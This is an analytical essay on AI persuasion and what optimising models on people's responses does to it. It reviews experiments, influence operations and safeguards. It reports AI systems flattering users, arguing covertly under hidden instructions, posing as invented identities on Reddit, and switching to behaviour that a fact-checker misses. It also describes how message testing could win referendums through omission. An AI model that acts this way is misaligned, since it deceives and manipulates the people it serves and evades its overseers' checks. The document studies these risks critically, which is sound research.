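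A larger A/B test would not have prevented the mistake, because users' approval was real and a larger test would only have measured it more precisely. The test didn't count the harm, just as the council's figures left out the village's losses. OpenAI has published no numbers from these tests and made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the new ratings contributed to the flattery. The company was able to correct the mistake within days because the flattery was so obvious. If the model had become only slightly more flattering, the same ratings would have risen by less, but perhaps nobody would have complained.

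### Finding the wording that wins

The public also judges many decisions from incomplete descriptions, and whoever writes the descriptions can test them. Suppose a government puts a national scheme like plan H to a referendum, and 48 per cent of voters would support it after reading a plain description. The government has a model write alternative descriptions and tests each one on 2,000 people. Assume the true effects of these descriptions have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, the largest spread that Hewitt and colleagues found among US campaign ads.

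Under the earlier formula for picking a winner, the best-scoring of ten descriptions would raise support by 1.7 points on average, to 49.7 per cent, and the scheme would fail. The best-scoring of 100 would raise it by 2.7 points, to 50.7 per cent, and the scheme would pass. If only 44 per cent supported the scheme to begin with, even a perfect test of 1,000 descriptions would raise support to just 48.5 per cent. On these assumptions, testing can change the result of a close vote but can't overturn a clear majority. The calculation also assumes that gains in a survey carry over in full to the ballot, which probably overstates the effect.

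None of the descriptions needs to contain a false statement. If half of them mention the flooded villages, and this lowers support by an average of 5 points, the winning description will almost certainly be one that doesn't mention them. The officials who choose it may never notice the omission, because they are comparing support figures. And if the government judges the model by public support for its proposals, it will count the referendum result as a success.

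### Personas that fake agreement

People also judge a policy by how many others seem to support it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., *Science*, 2026) argues that AI could fake this support. It describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a common goal in different voices and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. If enough of these accounts appear in separate communities, they can make a minority view look like broad agreement.

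Fake agreement persuades people because independent opinions are good evidence. Suppose a resident thinks plan H is equally likely to be good or bad, and knows that each neighbour has a 60 per cent chance of supporting a good plan and a 40 per cent chance of supporting a bad one. If ten neighbours independently support the plan, the odds that it is good are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98 per cent. But if the ten supporters are accounts run by one operator who would have praised any plan, their posts are not evidence and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

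Suspicion of fake accounts can also lead people to discount real agreement. Ten fake accounts would always agree, but ten honest neighbours rarely would, so unanimous support makes it more likely that the accounts are fake. If all ten support the plan, a resident who had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they were fake should put the probability that the plan is good at only 51 per cent, even if every neighbour was real. This may be why some operators would welcome having their fake accounts exposed, as Schroeder and colleagues suggest.

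The article's claims about testing are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues write that, with enough feedback, swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning versions and improve them faster than people could. In a passage on suppressing or mobilising voters, they write that reinforcement-learning agents "could run thousands of experiments per hour". In the most extreme case they describe, swarms spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election, become acceptable to the public. They call these pathways conditional and cite no case in which one has occurred.

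Millions of reliable tests would need a very large audience. If two posts draw reactions from 2 and 4 per cent of readers, detecting the difference would take about 1,200 readers per post by the rule of thumb, so a million such tests would take more than 2 billion views. On most platforms an algorithm decides who sees each post, so the two audiences would also differ. Reactions from other fake accounts would add more errors. A swarm could still learn from rough comparisons, as a bandit algorithm does, but those comparisons would measure readers' reactions rather than their beliefs.

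The article reports that campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US used deepfakes in 2024, and that a pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites, apparently to get them into language models' training data. It also acknowledges that Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

Other parts of the forecast have come closer to happening since January. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, *New York Times*, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts, write posts and coordinate them with very little human involvement. Its sources, US officials and security researchers, called the campaigns crude. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian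 operation that hid behind invented journalists and a think tank. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) gives some evidence of earlier activity. It used an automatic detector on posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-written text and coordinated posting.

None of this shows a swarm that tests its own messages and trains on the results. It can be hard even to tell whether a campaign is run by AI or by people using AI. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) therefore recommends treating autonomy as a matter of degree and looking at clues such as whether people edit the messages and how the accounts reorganise after a platform removes some of them.

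*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that it is also uncertain whether such campaigns change what people think. They may not need to. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Its guests, two Clemson University researchers, had traced invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. An operator can count searches and mentions within hours, so attention would be a far more practical reward than opinion for an automated system.

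### What could correct the picture

Owners usually have other evidence, including inspections, expert opinion and records of what a system did. Such records are very useful for checking coding agents. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each agent's report with its recorded actions. It scored 93 per cent on a combined measure of accuracy, about 13 points higher than the same model did when given a one-line request to find false claims. But evidence helps only if it affects the decision. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was wrong, and the company overruled them because the figures were good.

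Rivals and journalists can reveal what a campaign leaves out. In the referendum example, suppose a newspaper report about the flooded villages reaches a fifth of voters and lowers support among them by 10 points. Overall support falls by 2 points, from 50.7 to 48.7 per cent, and the scheme fails. The margins that testing can create are small enough for one effective reply to remove. Many experiments lack this protection. In El and Zou's study, for instance, people preferred the trained model's sales pitches, but nobody was there to contradict them.

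Schroeder and colleagues doubt that the two sides would be evenly matched. Platforms tend to spread posts that provoke outrage or fear, and honest campaigners won't impersonate people or deceive them. Fake accounts can also make a platform look more active and so raise its revenue, which gives it less reason to remove them. However, they note that people are becoming more sceptical of unverified content and may rely more on established news outlets. They don't estimate which tendency is stronger.

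Some hidden harms also become visible with time. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulation of what happened after they followed a model's advice before asking for their rating. In its experiments, training on immediate ratings made people more satisfied at first, but training on these later ratings left them better off. The method depends on the simulation including the relevant consequences. A simulation of plan H that stopped at the town boundary would miss the same harms as the council.

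Real outcomes can take a long time to appear. If a serious flood has a 5 per cent chance each year, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will happen within ten years of building the walls. When one comes, the villagers won't know how high the water would have risen without the walls. Some decisions also weaken the means of correcting them. For example, voters who come to regret postponing an election can't use that election to remove the people responsible.

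### Offers that are truly good

In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to offer them something that is truly in their interest and show them the evidence, whereas the argument so far assumes that persuasion depends on hiding something. A very capable AI could do this by finding deals that benefit both the other person and either itself or whoever deployed it. Binder compares such an AI to a market maker, a trader who earns a small margin by being ready to buy from any seller and sell to any buyer.

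Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the US Senate. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange theirs for seats they valued more. He learned who needed money, votes or help with local projects, and arranged deals among them. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he gained great power because they benefited from dealing with him.

This argument is partly reassuring, because an AI that can make good offers has less need to manipulate anyone, but honest offers can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose that 1,000 people can each accept a deal worth 5 points to them, and that each deal also gives the AI a little more power, which takes 0.01 points from every one of them. Accepting leaves a person 4.99 points better off than refusing, whatever the others do. But if everyone accepts, each person gains 5 points and loses 10. This can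 happen even if they all know these numbers in advance, because a person who refuses alone gives up nearly 5 points and hardly reduces the AI's power.

Competition might help, because rival AIs would have to offer better terms and keep less of the gains. Binder doubts that competition would stay balanced, since the AI that finds the best deals can use the proceeds to find even better ones. His essay reports no experiment, and Johnson is a single case. The essay's conclusion also depends on people being able to tell which offers are good for them.

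## Persuasion in experiments and in everyday life

In almost all the opinion experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk with a model or read its messages. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message, close the app or hear the opposite argument an hour later. Two studies from 2026 show how much this matters. In one, AI models out-argued some of the best human persuaders in paid conversations. In the other, a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly trying to change the minds of people who used it for everyday tasks, with little effect.

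### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg's team revised in November 2026, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments measured changes of opinion on UK policies much as the 2025 *Science* study did, but participants messaged either an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes without being told which.

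The human persuaders included competitors from world debating championships, who chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The AI models moved opinions by about 14 percentage points, and in the first experiment they moved them 6 points more than these debaters did. Some debaters then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have said at key moments, but they still moved opinions about 4 points less than the AI did.

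The AI normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the coached debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and the same delay, it no longer did better than they did. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Text messages and social media posts are short, so an AI would probably lose much of its advantage over a skilled person there. It would still cost less and could talk to thousands of people at once.

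In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. This three-to-one ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

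Participants were also giving away only a few pence of a bonus they had just received. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. Persuading people to give that much of their own money may be a very different task. The chat software may have slowed the canvassers too, since they couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing before their partner had replied.

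In September 2026, the researchers questioned the participants again. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they did with it.

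### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. These claims were easy for users to notice. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of a subtler attempt.

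The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a four-week introduction, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The other 1,738 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

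Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 (0.49 points). If the participants had voted on a UBI of $1,500 a month, the hidden argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the hidden argument runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the open conversation was at least about five times as effective, and possibly far more than ten times.

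The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it is connected to so many everyday subjects, and had expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade had done so. The researchers then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end.

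The two models behind the chatbot could themselves persuade people. In a separate paid experiment, an open conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

### From a conversation to a population

A simple formula separates the reasons why a strong effect in an experiment can become a weak one in a population:

population effect = share reached × effect when reached × share that lasts − what opponents undo

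To apply this to the study's numbers, we need to know how many people the chatbot argued with, because some of its mentions of UBI took no clear side. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by this increase to get an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among those reached. This assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through such arguments.

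They measured opinions at the end of the eight weeks, so the 0.068 already includes any fading up to then, and the share that lasts can be set to 1. No organised opponent answered the chatbot, so the last term is zero. The population effect is therefore 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.035, which matches the measured effect apart from rounding. This doesn't test the formula, because the 0.068 was calculated by dividing the measured effect by 0.51, but the formula makes it possible to change one factor at a time.

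| Case | Share reached | Effect when reached (SD) | Share that lasts | Population effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden argument, as measured | 0.51 | 0.068 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Hidden argument that reaches everyone | 1 | 0.068 | 1 | 0.068 |
| Open conversation with the same share of people | 0.51 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Open conversation with everyone, measured at once | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| The same after several months, if it fades as in Hackenburg's study | 1 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

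If the hidden argument had reached everyone, its effect would have doubled, but would still have been only a fifth as large as the open conversation's. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of two in the gap, and the argument's weaker effect on each person it reached accounts for a factor of five.

Several things made the encounters weak. The sentences mentioning UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat, and they appeared in the middle of conversations about something else. The researchers also measured the effect of the open chat immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the overall figure. These people were not a random group and the estimate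 is rough, but it suggests that the encounters seemed weak partly because their effect faded over time.

A pilot on the same platform gives a better idea of how fast such effects fade. For nine days, the researchers instructed the chatbot either to defend social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions ended, it was 0.03 and no longer significant.

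Repetition might make up for fading, but the study provides little evidence on this. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict how often each person would give the chatbot an opening. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the first group was no more persuaded. However, if every conversation had added the same small amount, the expected difference would have been only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed.

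The formula's last term matters most in a contest. If a newspaper discovered the hidden instruction and its report moved the average user 0.02 standard deviations back towards their original view, that would undo more than half of the shift achieved over the eight weeks.

### What large-scale testing could raise

Neither research team trained a model on the opinion changes it measured. Hackenburg's team chose prompts that had worked well in earlier studies and, for the donation experiment, the model that had performed best. Velez and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the wording of their hidden instruction. They scored each wording on how often and how naturally the chatbot raised UBI, and on whether it did so equally often for both sides. They did not score it on whether anyone changed their mind. Optimising on people's responses could therefore produce larger effects than either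 study found, though the increase would probably differ for each factor in the formula.

The share of people reached is the easiest factor to improve, because a system can count openings, clicks and replies within minutes. A text-message campaign, for example, could test different opening lines. If about 1 per cent of people reply, telling a 1.0 per cent reply rate from a 1.2 per cent one takes about 44,000 messages per version by the rule of thumb, so a list of 1.1 million voters is enough to compare 25 opening lines. Velez and colleagues nearly doubled their reach with two changes to the platform, without such tests, although some of the increase would have come with time anyway. Companion apps already optimise for attention. On Chai, selecting replies with a reward model increased the number of users who returned after a month by up to 30 per cent.

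Increasing the effect on the users who are reached is slower and more expensive, because it requires surveying people about their opinions. In the 2025 *Science* study, selection by a reward model increased the effect of open models by about a third. If a company achieved the same gain with hidden arguments and also reached 75 per cent of users instead of 51, the population effect would be 0.75 × 0.068 × 1.32, or 0.067 standard deviations. That is about twice the effect Velez and colleagues measured, but less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The calculation assumes that the additional users are as easy to persuade as the first ones.

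Testing is least useful for making effects last. Suppose two methods of persuasion leave effects of 1.9 and 2.4 percentage points after several months. Detecting the difference would take about 47,000 returning participants per method, but only 2,782 people answered the follow-up on policy in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. An optimiser would also have to wait months for each result, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Optimising for immediate effects would therefore be much easier, whether or not they last.

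A company could make its chatbot argue at greater length to increase the effect on each person, but people may then use the chatbot less. Even the restrained version in the experiment made users slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would otherwise have stopped using it.

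Velez and colleagues also had a model write openly persuasive replies to users' real opening messages, and scored them with a public reward model that predicts what users prefer. The subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones, and 0.76 higher where the open reply brought up UBI. Training on users' approval would therefore tend to discourage open political argument, while training on opinion change would tend to encourage it. A company that rewarded both might find arguments that persuade people without annoying them. No published experiment appears to have tried this on real users, so the results of Velez and colleagues don't set an upper limit on what hidden persuasion could achieve.

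Hackenburg's team published the data behind its results but only 24 of the transcripts, partly because others could use transcripts with recorded opinion changes to train persuasive models in this way.

### AI text messages in the 2026 midterms

Outside the laboratory, some 2026 US election campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who said he was "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. Such systems work from material the campaign has approved, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

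Most voters who are texted by an AI chatbot don't reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions. Just over 10,000 people replied, or about 1 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1 per cent. The firm also said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. Both statements can be true if each person receives several messages or if many replies, such as requests to stop, don't lead to a conversation.

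In paid conversations, AI models shifted opinions by roughly 13 percentage points. If each of the 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had become that much more likely to vote for Taylor, she would have gained about 1,300 votes, or 0.12 per cent of the people texted. The true number was probably much smaller. In Vector Political's experience, only 10 to 20 per cent of people who respond exchange ten or more messages, and an AI loses much of its advantage when messages are short. Taylor won by a wide margin, so we can't tell from the result whether the texts helped.

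Ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. Across 1.1 million people, that would be 2,750 additional voters, even if nobody replied. Turnout and persuasion are different outcomes, but this suggests that a simple reminder can have a larger total effect than a very persuasive conversation that hardly anyone has.

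The sellers hope that better conversations will bring more replies. Andrew Missey, co-founder of Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told Campaigns and Elections (*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*) that it wants to replace the usual "big block of information followed by a link" with an exchange about the voter's own questions. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, was more sceptical, telling NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it and that AI shouldn't be used to rescue "channels that people already hate". If she is right, one campaign's tests could raise its own reply rate, but many campaigns doing the same would make voters less likely to reply to any of them.

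Voters also approach chatbots on their own, so there is no need to get them to reply. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) notes that between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey question. Just before the midterms, the project had 160 people in five states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with the memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. In 576 answers to requests for voting advice, ChatGPT gave only two outright recommendations.

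A slant of this kind would not show up in the population effect. If a chatbot pushed Democrats slightly to the left and as many Republicans slightly to the right, the average would stay the same while the two groups moved apart. The audit examined only the answers, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changed. Other chatbots may be less cautious. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

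But such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

### Covert campaigns and the Reddit experiment

Covert influence operations don't ask for consent or disclose who is speaking, so they might achieve more than a campaign's labelled assistant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they have achieved very little. His main evidence is OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some got no replies from anyone else, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to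 their own posts.

This is good evidence that those five operations failed to find an audience, but weaker evidence about covert persuasion in general. OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, which may not be typical of the ones it misses. The operations also used models from 2024 or earlier. The scale measures spread, so an account that changed many minds within one small community would score low.

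In an experiment that came to light in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts in this kind of small community. The accounts joined r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users did not know they were part of an experiment. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors' ratings of arguments written in the forum's style had placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile.

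The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The users had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw. Some may have confided in a counsellor who did not exist, or given special weight to an invented experience. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

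Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. This is a fair point, since laboratory studies usually have to rule out such lies. But the deception also makes the result harder to interpret, because the accounts may have succeeded through their invented identities rather than their arguments.

The setting also favoured persuasion. People on the forum have chosen a subject, written down their view and asked for objections, so the AI accounts didn't have to find an audience. Users mark a reply as successful by publicly saying that it changed their view, but they may sometimes do this out of politeness, and it doesn't show whether the change lasted. An account could also rank high among users without changing many minds, because most replies on such a forum may persuade nobody. The experiment shows that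 AI accounts can persuade people who have asked for an argument, and can do so without being recognised as AI, but it provides little evidence about people who haven't asked for one.

### Disagreement about the real-world effect

Three writers concluded from this evidence in the autumn of 2026 that AI persuades much better in experiments than elsewhere. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that a chatbot must first get someone's attention, which is difficult, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and other political scientists that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That is a considerable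 advantage in a close race, but much smaller than one might expect from the low cost of generating text.

Linch's best guess is that current AI lies somewhere between the median person and the median professional in persuasion. He defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and spreading new ideologies, so a model can beat debaters in a 14-minute text debate and still be worse than a good diplomat or salesperson at most of these things. He also thinks that Hackenburg's team overstated the donation result, given how little money was involved. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments, though he is moderately uncertain and suspects that experiments don't bring out everything the models can do.

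Tadepalli goes furthest, saying flatly that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Besides the influence operations, he cites a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot. He finds the election results most compelling. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that. He reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

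The election results can't support this inference, because Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Polls can also miss for many other reasons, such as supporters of one party being less willing to answer or pollsters misjudging who will vote. A late October poll already includes any opinions that ads changed in September, so a gap between the polls and the result could show only persuasion after the polling.

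The likely effect is also far too small to see in such data. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that campaign ads in races below the presidential level had an effect of about 0.015 percentage points in the field in 2020. If AI made the ads twice as effective, the effect would be about 0.03 points, less than a hundredth of the polling error. Comparing races with more and fewer AI ads would hardly help. If polling errors vary between races with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing 20 races with 20 others could reliably detect only differences of about 3.6 points or more, even if the campaigns had assigned the ads at random.

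The ads are also a poor test of the abilities that impressed researchers, because an AI-generated ad is a fixed message, while the largest effects in experiments came from conversations in which the model could answer objections. Few campaigns used such conversations, and some of those were on the Democratic side, so we can't tell from the overall result which party should have gained from them.

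Tadepalli's conclusion is more convincing without the election results. If 1 or 2 per cent of voters reply, even a very persuasive chatbot can change few votes, whichever party wins. The reply rates support this directly for campaign texts, but they don't apply to an assistant that people already consult every day.

A campaign could measure the effect of its own AI texts by withholding them from a random tenth of its list. US voting records show who voted, so the campaign could compare turnout between the two groups after the election. Ballots are secret, so to find out whether the texts changed anyone's choice, the campaign would also have to survey both groups, including the 99 per cent of recipients who never replied.

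## Ways to limit or interrupt the process

Training a model on people's responses requires recording them, so the first chance to limit the process comes when an organisation decides whether to run an experiment. Academics usually need approval from an ethics board, but companies usually don't, as many people learned in 2014 when a study reported that Facebook had experimented on its users' emotions.

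### Experiments on users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread through posts. It hid some of the positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another, then counted the emotional words in their own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, and the same was true for negative posts and words. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect that small takes 16 / 0.02², or 40,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000 in each.

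Facebook did not ask these people for permission. When a company researcher and two academics published the results in June 2014, they treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although the policy had not mentioned research at the time of the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern, but noted that a private company did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects.

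Those rules mainly apply to research that the US government funds or conducts, so they generally don't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money. Facebook set up an internal review process later in 2014, but a company that reviews itself also decides which tests count as research, and it can easily classify an A/B test of an ad or a chatbot update as product development. Academics can also run experiments without consent, as the University of Zurich did on Reddit.

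Voluntary review can still be thorough. Akbulut and colleagues ran their nine manipulation studies under a Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics. Afterwards, participants watched a video about the study, read an explanation and took a compulsory quiz on it. The researchers considered it indefensible to cause real harm, so they measured changes in belief and small financial commitments instead. This protects participants, but it also means that such experiments can't show how often manipulation causes real harm.

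Outsiders can check a company's experiments only if they can see the data. Researchers found the fault in Upworthy's random assignment because they had its records. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, and detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Limiting access to approved researchers also makes it harder for others to train persuasive models on the data. Hackenburg's team withheld most of its transcripts partly for this reason.

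### Changing the reward

The most direct safeguard, once the data have been collected, is to leave raw approval out of the reward. In 2021, *Risks from AI persuasion* advised developers not to fine-tune models on naive customer feedback. Meta's experiments suggest that leaving hearts out of the reward would mean giving up an increase of up to 28 per cent in hearts, and that leaving clicks out would lose its ad model about two clicks per 1,000 views. If a click is worth $1 to an advertiser, the safeguard costs $2 per 1,000 views. That is little for one small shop, but a company that sells billions of views may not want to give up the money while its competitors still earn it.

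A developer can also keep approval in the reward and deduct points for false statements. The charity's assistant initially uses the false sewage figure in 10 per cent of its appeals, and training on approval alone raises that share to 45 per cent because visitors slightly prefer it. Suppose a second model checks every appeal, flags 80 per cent of the false figures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones. If each flag deducts 0.6 points, appeals with the false figure lose on average 0.45 points more than those with the true one, and training lowers the false figure's share to about 1 per cent. If the checker flags only 40 per cent of the false figures, the same deduction leaves the share at about 9 per cent, close to the initial 10 per cent.

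Checking need not be expensive. At an assumed one cent per claim, checking the 5.6 claims in an average conversation from the 2025 *Science* study would cost about 6 cents. By comparison, Barnes's budget for gathering opinions allowed about $3.33 for each ten-minute chat. If 31 per cent of visitors sign after reading the false figure and 30 per cent after reading the true one, cutting the false figure's share from 45 to 1 per cent would also lose the charity about four signatures per 1,000 visitors.

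A fact-checker would pass the flood barrier appeal that omits the costs, because nothing in it is false. To penalise the omission, somebody would have to decide which facts an honest appeal must include. Barnes worried that even careful attempts to make models truthful could lock in the biases of the people who define truthfulness. Models can also switch to behaviour that the checker misses, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did when it stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

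A company may lose little money by judging a reward by what people do later. On Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the worst at bringing users back after a month. A company that sells subscriptions would probably care more about returning users, while one that sells advertising by the minute might prefer longer conversations. Users who return are not necessarily better off, so the company would also have to ask people whether they were glad of its advice.

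To measure how much its messages have already changed people's views, a company needs a permanent control group that never receives the optimised versions. The group can be small. When it is compared with millions of other users, nearly all the noise comes from the control group, so the 16 in the rule of thumb falls to 8. Detecting a shift of 0.035 standard deviations, the effect of eight weeks of hidden argument, takes 8 / 0.035², or about 6,500 people. If only 5 per cent answer a survey, the company has to set aside about 130,000 people. On a service with 10 million users, forgoing a 6.7 per cent increase in clicks from that group would reduce total clicks by about 0.09 per cent.

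Such a group would have revealed some of the slower effects that a two-week test misses, but it works less well when persuasion spreads between people. If exposed users repeat an argument to friends in the control group, the measured difference shrinks even though the total effect on opinion grows.

### Tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how well it persuades and manipulates people. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of four risks to track under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, but it dropped the category in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back.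 OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for also dropping its requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models. A customer who trains a model on successful messages is fine-tuning it, and tests of the original model won't show the effects of that training.

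In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the highest level of cybersecurity risk. At the time, the company's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 rules. About two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

Manipulation reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how the company meets new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It describes three levels of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing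 a model beforehand.

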